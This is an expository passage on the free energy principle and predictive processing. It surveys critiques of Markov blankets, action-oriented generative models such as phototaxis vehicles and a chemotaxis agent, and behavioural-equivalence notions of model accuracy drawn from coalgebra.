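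Friston, Da Costa and Parr give an example of tracking in a small simulated soup of macromolecules. They fitted a curve that predicted the motion of external molecules from the electrochemical states of internal ones. The curve followed the motion fairly well, but they had first picked out the pattern of external motion that varied most closely with the internal states. The simulation therefore shows that some aspect of the external motion was predictable from the internal states, but not how much of it was.

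### Which systems qualify

The claim that synchrony amounts to inference also depends on conditions that many systems may not meet. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) noticed in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that the literature defined a Markov blanket in two ways. Under the first definition, internal and external states never act directly on each other, internal states never act directly on the sensors, and external states never act directly on the effectors. Under the second, internal and external states are statistically independent given the present state of the blanket.

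Biehl and colleagues proved that neither implies the other. In one of their counterexamples, four variables influence each other only along the permitted routes, but the internal and external variables have a correlation of about 0.15 when the blanket is held fixed. The reverse can happen in the bacterium. Da Costa and colleagues give equations of motion in which the internal and external variables influence each other directly, yet which produce exactly the steady state of the worked case. The synchronisation map is therefore the same whether or not the inside and outside interact only through the membrane.

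Biehl and colleagues mainly challenged the claim in Friston's 2013 paper *Life as we know it* that the internal states of any such system move so as to reduce free energy and end up encoding the correct posterior. They found counterexamples to the claim about free energy, and showed that even where it holds, the divergence between the encoded belief and the posterior can be arbitrarily large. Friston's proof had assumed that a divergence with zero slope everywhere must be at its minimum, but such a divergence could be constant at any value.

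Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both definitions, and admitted that early versions had not made this explicit. They also argued that the size of the divergence does not matter as long as it is constant, because the system then moves in the same way, but they conceded that nothing guarantees a constant divergence. Their argument may keep the description of the motion valid, but it does not show that the system's estimates are accurate. An agent whose estimate of the temperature was always three standard deviations too high would have a constant divergence of 4.5 nats, and on this argument it would count as inferring the temperature.

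Later versions of the theory avoid the counterexamples by attaching beliefs to the expected internal state instead of the actual one. But as Biehl and colleagues point out, the expected internal state is a function of the blanket, so it is no longer clear that the inside of the system carries the beliefs. Their point applies to the bacterium, because its membrane is a better indicator of the state of the water than its interior is.

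To find out how often systems satisfy both definitions, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied the simplest candidates, linear systems whose parts influence each other weakly, in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*. A sensor or effector that acts on both the inside and the outside usually creates a dependence between them. Fixing its present state does not remove this dependence, because its past states also affected both sides and are not fixed. The dependence disappears if the influences happen to cancel. It also disappears if the influences are weak and run in a one-way loop from world to sensor to interior to effector and back.

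The derivation of the free energy principle also restricts solenoidal flow, the part of a system's motion that circulates among equally probable states, as a planet goes round its orbit. In the version that Aguilera and colleagues examined, this flow cannot link the external, sensory, active and internal states to one another. They showed that influences between these groups must then be symmetrical, so an eye would have to affect a lamp as strongly as the lamp affects the eye. The restriction also removes direct links from sensors to the interior and from effectors to the world. Friston, Da Costa and Parr had suggested that this arrangement might be very common in cells, where the outer membrane covers the filaments that move it, and had proposed a more general version for creatures with brains. Aguilera and colleagues could not see how to connect the general version with free energy minimisation.

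The map itself is much more common. Aguilera and colleagues found that it exists in a broad class of linear systems and does not depend on a Markov blanket, because almost any third variable correlated with two others will provide such a map between them. For instance, given the day's temperature, a town's expected ice cream sales determine the expected number of swimmers in its lake, but this does not mean that the ice cream shops are inferring the number of swimmers. For synchrony to count as inference, the extra conditions must also hold, and they rarely do in the systems studied.

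Aguilera and colleagues also questioned whether the theory describes what such systems do over time. The theory takes the average direction in which a system moves whenever its blanket is in a given state as a guide to how the expected state will change. But the average direction and the actual change can differ completely, because the average ignores how the system reached that blanket state. In one two-variable example, the system spirals towards its resting point while the average points away from it. In a simulation, the trajectory implied by the average wandered off at random, unlike the real one.

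### Replies, and the move from states to paths

Defenders have conceded much of the mathematical criticism. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that Aguilera and colleagues found a real ambiguity in how the theory describes the movement of the most likely state, but dispute the critics' treatment of surprisal and free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls the criticisms "mathematically correct" but not fatal. A linear system settles, on average, at a fixed point, so he thinks that it can match its surroundings but has nothing to track, and that the principle was never going to reveal much about it. This is a reasonable defence of the principle, but it also means the systems in which the map is easiest to calculate are poor evidence for tracking.

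Another reply is that Markov blankets become more likely as systems grow. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derived exact conditions under which restricted influence between parts of a system produces statistical independence. If each part of a large system interacts only with its neighbours, most of the terms that could violate these conditions are zero, and the chance that all of them vanish approaches one as the system grows. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concludes that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that the argument depends on interactions being local, and they leave checking this in realistic models to future work. Neither side has settled the question for brains, which are neither linear nor weakly coupled and have many long-range connections.

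The more important change has been to define the blanket over paths, meaning whole histories of states. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) states that the blanket applies to paths and not to steady-state distributions. According to *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (2025), the limits on which states influence which then suffice to make internal and external paths independent, given the paths of the sensors and effectors. It is easy to see why. Under these limits, the next change in the external states and the sensors does not depend directly on the internal states, and the next change in the internal states and the effectors does not depend directly on the external ones. If the noise in each of the four groups is also independent of the noise in the others, the probability of a complete history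 splits into two factors:

p(η-path, μ-path, b-path) = f(η-path, b-path) × g(μ-path, b-path).

Once the blanket's path is known, the internal path carries no further information about the external one, provided that this was already true of their starting points. This removes the mismatch that Biehl and colleagues identified between the two definitions, because the past states that caused it are now held fixed. It also removes the need for a steady state, which is an advantage for any theory of animals that learn. However, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) and *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) still present the map in its steady-state form.

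In the path version described in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), the most likely internal path sets the parameters of a posterior over external states. A single chemical with no internal organisation can provide such a map between paths, although this sounds more demanding than matching averages at a moment. Suppose that the chemical in the bacterium drifts towards the current state of the membrane at a rate equal to the gap between them, plus some noise, and does not affect the membrane in return. Its expected level m then obeys dm/dt = b − m, where b is the expected state of the membrane, so b = m + dm/dt. Anyone who knew the expected internal path could work out the whole expected path of the membrane, and from that the expected path of the temperature or of anything else outside.

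Theorists also disagree about whether a Markov blanket guarantees a map, meaning a function that relates internal states to the environment across the blanket. In *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2025) write that it does. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), which tests a blanket condition on simulated chemical spots that replicate, treats the map as a separate requirement. The second view is right, at least for steady states, as the example of the animal with two light sensors shows.

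Ramstead and colleagues explicitly stipulate that the divergence between the system's belief and the posterior vanishes. They call the inference a "useful explanatory fiction" that the object itself may or may not entertain, which brings them close to the view that the model belongs to the scientist. If so, the theory cannot also be evidence that the beliefs of real organisms are accurate. That evidence would have to come from measurements. Da Costa and colleagues describe recording an organism's internal states, its surroundings and the interface between them, then testing for a blanket and for a map, which they called an outstanding challenge in 2021.

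## Models built for action rather than accuracy

A baseball fielder can catch a high ball without working out where it will land. If she runs so that the ball seems to climb through her field of view at a steady speed, she will end up in the right place. Clark (2015) uses this example in *Radical Predictive Processing* to argue that a generative model need only capture what matters for the agent's actions.

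The trick depends on geometry. Ignore air resistance and the fielder's height, and suppose that she is already standing where the ball will land. Let the ball stay in the air for T seconds and move horizontally at speed u, and let g be the acceleration due to gravity. After t seconds the ball is u(T − t) away from her along the ground and ½gt(T − t) above it. The tangent of the angle at which she looks up is the height divided by the distance:

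tan α = ½gt(T − t) / u(T − t) = gt / 2u.

This tangent grows at a constant rate. If the ball will land behind her, its growth speeds up, and if the ball will land in front of her, its growth slows down. She can therefore run back in the first case and forward in the second without estimating g, u, T or the landing point. Clark reports that fielders who have to stand still and predict where a ball will land usually do rather badly, which makes sense if they normally rely on running.

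### Frugal models and the animal's own world

On what Clark calls the conservative reading of predictive processing, the brain builds an inner copy of the world so rich that it can "throw away the world" and plan with the copy. On the radical reading, which he prefers, the brain relies wherever it can on strategies that take little computation and make use of the body and surroundings. For example, Dana Ballard and colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. People looked at the pattern before and after picking up a block, apparently remembering either its colour or its position but not both. They didn't need to memorise the pattern because they could look at it again.

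Clark argues that predictive processing favours such shortcuts because a model's score is its accuracy minus its complexity, and a model with fewer parameters is less complex. But this complexity penalty is too weak to keep out useless detail. Under a common approximation, each extra parameter lowers the score by half the natural logarithm of the number of observations, or about 2.3 nats for a hundred readings. The rain agent gained 12 nats over a hundred readings by learning how often it rains. The gain grows in proportion to the number of readings, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm. With enough readings, any detail that improves prediction will therefore raise the model's score, even if the agent has no use for it.

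The model stays frugal mainly because Clark defines accuracy as the ability to predict the "task-salient sensory flux". Precision weighting selects what is salient. The fielder's brain gives a high weight to errors about the ball's apparent acceleration and hardly any to errors about the crowd. Clark thinks that slow learning, also driven by prediction error, sets these weights. That may explain how the fielder learns to catch the ball this way, but not why catching it is her task.

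In *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, Williams (2017) explains why some things matter to an organism and others do not. An organism has to stay within a narrow range of states to survive, and its brain predicts its input to keep it there. What counts as surprising therefore depends on the kind of organism. Being under water, for example, is surprising for a rabbit but not for a trout. Williams concludes that the content of a generative model is relative to the organism, and that the model serves "pragmatic success, not veridical representation". The model covers the animal's *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the surroundings as they matter to that animal, and treats the rest as noise. Williams quotes the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who thinks it would be "metabolically reckless" to model the world accurately in a detached way.

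The organism's needs also limit how much of the world its brain models. This answers a worry that Williams takes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who asked what would stop a brain that builds scale models from trying to model the entire universe.

Williams still requires a model to be accurate enough about the causes that bear on what the organism does. He agrees with Gładziejewski that a model guides action successfully because its structure resembles the structure of the world. One of Uexküll's examples was the tick, which finds mammals by the smell of butyric acid. A tick's model could leave out nearly everything about deer, but it must correctly link the smell with blood. Williams's position concerns what models are for and what they cover, so it is compatible with the structural account of what makes them accurate. A rival to that account would have to show that a model can be useful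 even if it is false or does not describe the world at all.

### Vehicles that steer by light

Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, built an agent of this kind. They simulated a small round vehicle with two noisy light sensors and two motors, one for each wheel. It receives four signals, the brightness at each sensor and the speed of each wheel, and its model has one hidden state for each signal. The model has no variable for the position of the lamp or of the vehicle. It treats each signal as a hidden state plus noise, and links the hidden states crosswise:

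speed of left wheel = brightness on the right + noise

speed of right wheel = brightness on the left + noise.

This is wrong as a description of the world, because light does not turn wheels, but the vehicle acts to make its predictions come true. When the lamp is on its left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel speeds up and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. Baltieri and Buckley ran ten vehicles from random starting positions, varying the precisions by up to about 20%, and the vehicles still steered to the light. In the run they examined most closely, free energy reached its minimum in less than a tenth of a second, while the vehicle took about two seconds to reach the lamp. The vehicle's model contained an expectation about how brightness and wheel speed go together, and no goal of reaching the lamp.

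Baltieri and Buckley changed the links to produce a "coward" that speeds away from the light, a "lover" that approaches and slows down, and an "explorer" that moves slowly near the light and speeds up as it leaves. All three minimise free energy as soon as their wheels turn as the links specify. If the lamp is where the vehicle recharges its battery, the coward's model is useless to it, but its free energy does not indicate this. Judging the model's usefulness requires an outside standard, such as whether the battery lasts.

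It is also debatable whether the vehicle has a false model of the world. Once it is moving, its wheel speeds match the brightness on the opposite sides, so the model correctly describes a relation that the vehicle itself maintains. The model predicts nothing about the light, since it treats all levels of brightness as equally likely. Baltieri and Buckley acknowledge that one could deny that this is a generative model "in its purest sense", but reply that a model in an embodied agent should be judged by whether it allows the agent to perform its task. However, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had already described vehicles that perform the same task with direct wiring, and few people would say that a wire has a model of light. The inference does smooth the signals somewhat, and Baltieri and Buckley mention preliminary results suggesting that this makes their vehicle more robust than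 Braitenberg's in very noisy surroundings.

In a later commentary, *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) state the general view that generative models "need not be veridical representations of the environment". They cite their own work, which treats PID control, a standard engineering method, as active inference with a linear model that only approximates how the world behaves. A PID controller in a car's cruise control, for example, responds to the current gap between the actual and desired speed, the gap accumulated over time and how fast the gap is changing.

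Suppose a hill pulls a car back with a force of 600 newtons, and its cruise controller adds 20 newtons for every metre the car has fallen behind where it would have been at the desired speed. The car slows at first, but once it is 30 metres behind, the extra force cancels the hill's pull and the car can hold the desired speed again. On a hill that pulls twice as hard, the gap settles at 60 metres. Nobody gave the controller a variable for the slope, yet the gap it accumulates ends up proportional to the slope's pull. A system can therefore come to carry accurate information about its surroundings even if nobody designed it to describe them.

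### Learning from goals and from curiosity

The vehicle's designers gave it its model. Tschantz and colleagues studied how an agent might learn its model, using a simulated bacterium that has to find the source of a chemical. At each step the bacterium senses whether the chemical gradient in front of it is positive or negative, which depends on whether it is facing the source. It can run, which moves it one unit forward, or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. Its model contains only the sign of the gradient, not its own position or the source's. It starts with random beliefs about how running and tumbling change the gradient, and learns from experience.

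Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning. One group of agents chose actions they expected to produce positive gradients, which they preferred. Another chose actions they expected to learn the most from, and a third acted at random. The fourth minimised *expected free energy*, which combines the preference for positive gradients with the value of information. For each group and each length of training, the researchers averaged the results over 300 learned models.

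To test a model, the researchers placed an agent 400 units from the source and gave it 1,000 steps, with no further learning. All the agents minimised expected free energy during the test, so any differences came from the models. To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated the KL divergence of each model from a "true" model with the same variables and unlimited training. In a separate test, they trained agents for 4,000 steps and counted how many then failed to get at least 50 units closer to the source.

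| How the agent chose actions while learning | Accuracy of its model | Success in finding the source | Failures after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| For preferred observations | Lowest | Little better than with no learning | 36% |
| For information | Highest | Improved with training | None |
| At random | About as high | Improved with training | None |
| For both (expected free energy) | Clearly below the two highest | Best, and after the least training | None |

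The best performers thus did not have the most accurate models. They spent much of their training running up the gradient, so they learned more than any other group about what running does in a positive gradient, and much less about everything else.

Tschantz and colleagues conclude that such models support adaptive behaviour "because of" their departures from the truth. Their results support the weaker claim that the models can do so despite those departures. Suppose that running in a positive gradient keeps it positive 99% of the time, and that tumbling gives a positive gradient half the time. An agent that looks one step ahead for positive gradients should run, and it will do so whether it puts the chance after tumbling at 20%, 50% or 90%. Correcting its errors about tumbling would not change what it does, so having them neither helps nor harms it. The successful agents did well because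 they used their limited experience to learn what they most needed to know.

The same arithmetic explains the failures. Suppose early bad luck leads an agent to believe that running keeps the gradient positive only 40% of the time. It tumbles instead and gets a positive gradient half the time, as it expected. Because it never runs, it never learns that 40% is wrong. Tschantz and colleagues call this a "bad bootstrap", and they found such a belief when they examined one of the failed models. Extending the training from 4,000 to 10,000 steps made no difference.

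Valuing information gets the agent out of the trap. Tschantz and colleagues gave a model of this kind to an agent that minimised expected free energy. The agent tumbled for about 900 steps, until it had so little left to learn from tumbling that it tried running and discovered that running works.

The agents that pursued only their preferences did best on what Tschantz and colleagues call "active accuracy", meaning they made the smallest errors in predicting the results of the actions they chose for themselves. This accuracy is worth little if the agent behaves badly, since an agent that only tumbles can become very good at predicting tumbling.

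The comparison also covers only one kind of inaccuracy. All four groups of agents represented the gradient with the same two values, so even the "true" model leaves out where anything is. Agents with this representation can still find the source, which shows that a model can work despite omitting a great deal.

### Whether movement requires a false prediction

A stronger claim is that some falsehoods are necessary. Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, argues for this from the way active inference explains movement:

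1. To reach for a pencil, the brain predicts what the eyes and muscles would sense if the arm were moving.
2. The arm is still at rest, so the actual signals contradict the prediction.
3. The brain can remove the error by accepting that the arm is at rest, or it can keep the prediction and let reflexes move the arm until the signals match.
4. Which of these happens depends on precision. If the brain gives the signals from the resting arm a high weight, they correct the prediction and no movement follows.
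5. The brain must therefore lower its estimate of the precision of these signals just before the movement.
6. The signals are no noisier than they were a moment earlier, so the lowered estimate is wrong.

Some numbers make the mechanism clearer. Suppose that the brain predicts the hand to be 10 centimetres forward, with a precision of 1, and that the senses report it at 0, with a precision of 9. The best estimate is the average weighted by precision, (1 × 10 + 9 × 0) / 10, or 1 centimetre, so the prediction has almost gone. If the brain lowers the sensory precision to 1/9, the estimate is 9 centimetres and the reflexes have something to aim for. (The errors that reach the reflexes in the spinal cord must keep a high weight, because they drive the muscles.)

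Two things here could be useful falsehoods. One is the estimate that the hand is forward when it is not. Hohwy suggested this to Wiese, who discusses it briefly and sets it aside. The estimate may look like a false belief about the present, and in the account above it functions as one, because the brain compares it with current sensory input.

A true belief about the future would not move the hand. If the brain predicted only that the hand would reach the pencil in half a second, it would usually be right, but that prediction would not conflict with a hand that is at rest now. The reflexes would have no error to remove, and the brain would have no reason to give sensory signals less weight.

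The prediction that the hand is moving could also be a goal. Wiese points out that a desire for hot tea is not false just because there is no tea. One way to tell a belief from a goal is to hold the hand down. A person who believes her hand is moving should then change her mind, but a person who wants it to move can go on wanting that. Wiese doubts that the prediction is simply a desire, because in his account it can behave in either way, depending on the precision of the senses.

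Other versions of active inference separate an agent's goals from its beliefs about its current situation. Tschantz and colleagues describe their bacterium's expectation of positive gradients as false from a passive point of view, but the bacterium uses this expectation only to choose actions. It infers the current gradient from its observation and its beliefs about running and tumbling, so the expectation doesn't lead it to conclude that it is facing the source. If it climbs successfully, most of the gradients it meets are positive. The expectation seems to be a goal, which an agent can have without believing anything false.

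The other candidate, which Wiese defends, is the lowered estimate of sensory precision. Acting does not make this estimate true. For example, Baltieri and Buckley's vehicle has noiseless motors, yet it moves only if its model treats the wheel-speed signals as much less precise than both the light signals and the links between light and wheels. When Baltieri and Buckley made the wheel-speed signals more precise than those links, the vehicle inferred the brightness correctly but did not move.

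Wiese also cites evidence from people, who press too hard when they try to match a force with a finger but do well when they apply the force through a robot controlled by a joystick. We would expect this if the brain turns down the senses during its own movements. People who are moving also feel stimuli applied by an experimenter less, although they cannot predict these stimuli from their own motor commands. This counts against a rival theory, which says that the brain predicts the effects of its motor commands and that people feel predictable effects less.

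Andy Clark objected that if the brain sets precision by directing attention in the best way, it is odd to call the result a misrepresentation. Wiese replies that the setting is best for acting but still wrong about the noise. He also denies that the setting is a mere switch, because the brain turns the signals down without turning them off. That reply isn't enough, since a volume knob also has many settings, and turning it down does not misrepresent the radio signal. A better defence is that precision belongs to the model's observation map, p(o | s). If the brain uses the same quantity to judge how far to trust its senses when it is not moving, then that quantity has a correct value, and the brain departs from it in order to move.

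Another objection is that a correct estimate might be better still, which would make the error merely tolerable. Wiese answers that correcting the error would prevent movement unless the brain compensated by becoming more confident in its predictions. In simulations by Harriet Brown and colleagues, an agent that did this could move, but it also inferred a nonexistent outside force pushing against it. Wiese suggests that something similar happens in schizophrenia, since patients are better than other people at matching forces but also prone to delusions.

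If active inference is right about how movement starts, this is a good example of an error that an agent needs, though a brief and narrow one. The arm reaches the pencil only because the rest of the model is right about where the pencil is and what reaching for it feels like.

### When the goal or the surroundings change

The main objection to models built for action is that they fit one task and fail when the task changes. If Clark's fielder wants to warn a spectator that the ball is about to hit him, for example, she needs to know where it will land, but her running strategy never gives her an estimate of that. A bacterium that has learned to climb towards a chemical knows little about running in negative gradients, which it would have to do if the chemical became harmful. When Tschantz and colleagues reversed the preference before training, the agents that acted on it learned mainly about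 running in negative gradients instead. Tschantz and colleagues trained each agent for a single goal, so their results do not show how much worse an agent would perform if its goal changed.

They concede that a fuller model might do better when a new task requires new patterns of movement. But if the new task reuses old patterns, as running reuses parts of walking, they expect a model built for action to help, because the agent has fewer possibilities to search. They leave testing this to future work.

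An agent that values information can also start exploring again when its usual actions stop working, but this takes time. The trapped bacterium tumbled for about 900 steps before it tried running, nearly as long as the whole 1,000-step test. Tschantz and colleagues had set a slow learning rate, so the figure means little, but an animal whose usual escape route has just closed may not have time to experiment.

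Clark replies that brains have both strategies that need little computation and rich models, and use precision weighting to switch between them as the situation requires. Pezzulo (2023) similarly suggests that organisms may have an array of generative models, some of which support simple cycles of perception and action. He writes that the brain learns them to navigate the world adaptively, "not (or not solely)" to understand it.

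This is a plausible picture of human beings, but anyone who accepts it grants much of the objection. A rich model can help in a new situation only if it is right about things the old tasks did not depend on. The brain also has to know which strategy is reliable when, and it can be wrong about that too.

The simulations reveal little about whether frugal models would work for more complex tasks. *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics* (2021), a review, describes the light-seeking vehicle and the bacterium as basic proofs of concept. It also raises the problem of scale for another of Baltieri and Buckley's controllers, which managed a system with only one degree of freedom. The bacterium's model only has to rank running above tumbling in a positive gradient and below it in a negative one. Random beliefs would get both comparisons right about a quarter of the time, and some of the agents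 found their way without any training. Each additional goal adds comparisons that the model must get right, which leaves less room for harmless errors. Theorems about agents with many goals make this point precise.

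## Accuracy as making the same predictions

A generative model could predict an agent's sensory input exactly, whatever the agent did, and still have hidden states unlike anything in the world. In *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing*, Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai argue that such a model can be good enough. In their view, the generative model should match the generative process in behaviour (its outputs over time) but need not match it in structure.

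The proposal avoids a difficulty with the structural account. Kiefer and Hohwy's measure of misrepresentation applies only if the model and the world have the same variables, and they may not. But they always share the observations, because the model has to predict the signals that the world produces.

### Comparing systems by their behaviour

Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai use tools from computer science, where researchers often need to know whether two processes can be told apart from their behaviour alone. They treat both the model and the world as *coalgebras*. A coalgebra is a set of states with a rule that gives, for each state, what an observer sees and which states can follow it.

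For example, an ordinary push-button lamp has two states, on and off, and each press switches between them. Suppose another lamp has a counter that goes up by one with each press, from 0 to 3 and then back to 0, and the lamp is lit whenever the count is odd. If we map 0 and 2 to "off", and 1 and 3 to "on", we preserve both whether the lamp is lit and what a press does. A map like this from the states of one system to those of another is called a homomorphism.

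Suppose a third lamp works in the same way but counts from 0 to 5. Someone pressing the buttons could never tell the lamps apart, yet there is no homomorphism between the two counting lamps in either direction. After four presses the smaller counter is back where it started but the larger one is not, and after six presses the reverse is true.

*Kleene Algebra* (2025) uses a similar pair of systems to motivate a more general idea, *bisimulation*. A bisimulation is a relation between the states of two systems. Related states must look the same, and the same input must take them to states that are also related. One bisimulation between the two lamps relates odd counts to odd counts and even counts to even counts. According to *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), Milner and Park introduced the idea around 1980 for systems without probabilities,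 and Larsen and Skou extended it to probabilistic systems in 1991.

Many types of system also have a *final coalgebra*, which is in effect a catalogue of every possible behaviour. For the lamps, each entry records whether the light is on after every possible series of presses. *Generalizing determinization from automata to coalgebras* (Silva, Bonchi and colleagues, 2013) calls two states behaviourally equivalent if they have the same entry. For the systems that matter here, two states are behaviourally equivalent exactly when they are related by a bisimulation.

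Neither counting lamp is a simplified version of the other, since each makes distinctions that the other lacks. So a model can behave exactly like the world without being a simplified version of it.

### Matching individual states

Once a system involves chance, there is more than one way to compare behaviour. Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai start by comparing the states of the two POMDPs directly. A state s of the world and a state s′ of the model are equivalent if

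1. they give every observation the same probability, p(o | s) = p(o | s′), and
2. for every action, they have the same total probability of leading into each class of equivalent states.

By this standard, a model can be simpler than the world and still be fully accurate. Suppose the world has a dry state and two rainy states, drizzle and downpour. The sensor reads wet with probability 0.9 in both rainy states, and both turn dry overnight with probability 0.3. Drizzle and downpour may turn into each other at different rates, but both have a total probability of 0.7 of staying rainy, and only that total affects the readings. A model with a single rainy state, which reads wet with probability 0.9 and turns dry with probability 0.3, therefore gives every series of readings the right probability. Ignoring the difference between drizzle and downpour doesn't make the agent's predictions worse, because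 its sensor could never have revealed that difference.

This test is also harder to pass by accident than Kiefer and Hohwy's, which requires a match between causal graphs. The theory that black bile causes fever passed their test just by having one arrow in the right place. To pass this one, it would also have to get the probabilities of the symptoms right. If it did, calling the hidden state "black bile" would not count against it.

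But matching states one by one rules out some models that no series of readings could show to be wrong. Suppose an agent's sensor reads wet on 90% of days in one town and on 10% of days in another, and a fair coin toss each night decides which town the agent will be in the next day. The agent's readings are then independent, and each is wet with probability 0.5. A model with a single state that reads wet half the time gives every series of readings the right probability. But neither town has an equivalent in this model, because 0.9 and 0.1 both differ from 0.5.

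The timing of hidden events causes the same problem. Suppose that whether it will rain on Wednesday is settled on Monday in the world, but not until Tuesday night in the model. If no reading before Wednesday reveals the outcome, the two yield identical predictions. But by Monday evening the world is in a state that makes rain on Wednesday either certain or impossible, and the model is not yet in such a state. Silva and colleagues point out the same problem in simpler machines, where bisimulation separates states that accept exactly the same strings of symbols but branch differently.

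Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai reject this comparison as too strict, mainly because it requires the model's transitions to mirror transitions between real states of the world. Defenders of action-oriented models deny that such mirroring is necessary.

### Matching Bayesian beliefs

Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai next try comparing beliefs. An observer who knows how a POMDP works can hold a belief about its hidden state, in the form of a probability distribution, and use Bayes' rule to update it after each observation. These beliefs are the states of a new system called a *belief MDP* (a Markov decision process, or MDP, is one whose present state is not hidden). They build one belief MDP from the world's POMDP and another from the model's. They count two beliefs as equivalent if, for every action, both have the same total probability of leading into each class of equivalent beliefs.

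The condition is trivial because it leaves out the observations that drive the updates. If we put all the beliefs from both systems into one class, every belief leads into that class with probability 1, so every belief is equivalent to every other. A model that predicts constant rain would then match the Sahara. Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai credit Nathaniel Virgo with pointing out the problem and conclude that the condition is too loose. They consider making the states visible as outputs, but then the model's states would have to be the same as the world's. Making rewards visible would also help, but predictive processing usually doesn't use rewards.

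The obvious repair is to include observations in the condition again. Castro, Panangaden and Precup had already studied two ways of doing so in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In the weaker version, equivalent beliefs must also give every observation the same probability. They found a counterexample, which can be illustrated with weather. Suppose mornings are wet or dry with even odds. In the world, hot afternoons follow wet mornings and cold afternoons follow dry ones, but the model reverses these pairings. The model still gives the right odds for the morning. In both systems, seeing the morning also leaves an observer certain of a hot afternoon half the time and certain of a cold one half the time. The weaker condition therefore holds, although the model gets every afternoon wrong.

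Their stronger version adds that if both observers take the same action and see the same thing, their updated beliefs must again be equivalent. The model with the muddled afternoons fails this condition after the first morning.

### Matching distributions over states

Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai take another route. They keep the observations but follow probability distributions that no observation updates. Let w be a distribution over the world's states. It gives each observation the probability

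p(o | w) = Σ w(s) p(o | s),

and after action a it becomes a new distribution,

w⁺(s̃) = Σ w(s) p(s̃ | s, a),

where both sums run over all states s. The model's distributions, w′, work the same way. Two distributions w and w′ are equivalent if they give every observation the same probability and if, for every action, the distributions that follow them are equivalent too.

The construction comes from Silva and colleagues, who generalised a standard method for machines that can move from one state to any of several others. The method tracks the set of all states the machine might be in, which changes deterministically. For a POMDP, the distribution w replaces the set.

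The coin model now matches the world of the agent that changes towns. If w starts at even odds for the two towns, each night's toss keeps it there, so the probability of a wet reading is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 every day, as the model predicts. Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai think this comparison "seemingly hits a sweet spot". It allows the model to be much simpler than the world, and in their view an agent that has reduced its free energy as far as possible will satisfy the condition on observations.

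The definition has a flaw, however, which appears if nobody moves the agent. Suppose it starts in either town with even odds and stays there for good. With no transitions between towns, w remains at even odds and the probability of a wet reading on any given day is still 0.5. The coin model therefore meets the definition here as well. But the readings are no longer independent. The probability that the first two are both wet is

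0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41,

whereas the coin model makes it 0.25. After one wet reading, the agent is in the wetter town with probability 0.9, so the right forecast for the next day is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The coin model still says 0.5.

The reason is that each entry in the catalogue of behaviours gives only one output for each series of inputs, as *Trace semantics via determinization for probabilistic transition systems* (2018) explains for machines of this general type. Here the inputs are actions, and the output is a set of probabilities for the observation at the end of the series. An entry therefore contains the right odds for each day taken separately, but not how one day's reading changes the odds for the next.

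A model can even meet the definition while contradicting the world. Suppose that wet and dry days strictly alternate, and that the first day is equally likely to be wet or dry. The model also gives the first day even odds, but it treats every later day as the same as the first. Each day has a 0.5 probability of being wet in both the world and the model, so the two count as equivalent. But once the first day's weather is known, the model assigns probability 1 to the same weather on the second day, which is always wrong.

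Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai say that their comparison tests pure prediction from the dynamics "without taking into account new evidence", but they do not discuss which inadequate models pass as a result. Requiring the model to have an equivalent for every possible distribution over the world's states, not only the one the agent starts with, would rule out the coin for the agent that stays put. It would also rule out the coin for the agent that changes towns every night, even though the coin's predictions are perfect there. For example, certainty of being in the wetter town gives a wet reading a probability of 0.9, which no state of the coin model does.

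They also speculate that their distributions may be related to what Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, call predictive beliefs. These are beliefs about the present state based on everything observed up to the previous moment. The two differ, because after a wet reading, the predictive belief of the agent that stays put gives the wetter town a probability of 0.9, while the distribution w still gives it 0.5.

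The flaw matters particularly for predictive processing, because free energy depends on the patterns that the definition ignores. The coin model has an average surprisal of 0.693 nats per reading. An agent whose model includes both towns soon infers which one it is in, and its average surprisal then falls to 0.325 nats. Over a hundred readings, the total difference is about 36 nats, three times what the rain agent gained by learning how often it rains. An agent that could consider both models and chose between them by free energy would abandon the coin model within days.

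### The probability of every sequence

A stricter test closes the gap. For every series of actions and every series of observations, the model and the world must agree on the probability of those observations given those actions:

p_model(o₁, …, oₙ | a₁, …, aₙ) = p_world(o₁, …, oₙ | a₁, …, aₙ).

Dividing the probability of a series by the probability of its opening part gives a forecast of the rest, as in 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. Agreement on the probability of every series therefore implies agreement on every forecast after every possible history. Castro and colleagues proved that this test, with rewards included, is equivalent to their stronger condition on beliefs, which takes full account of the observations.

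The table shows the results of the four comparisons for the examples, including the rain agent with the wrong prior and the one that misjudges its sensor, expecting wet readings on only 42% of rainy days.

| Model and world | Same states | Same beliefs | Same distributions | Same sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rainy state for drizzle and downpour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coin, for an agent that changes towns | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
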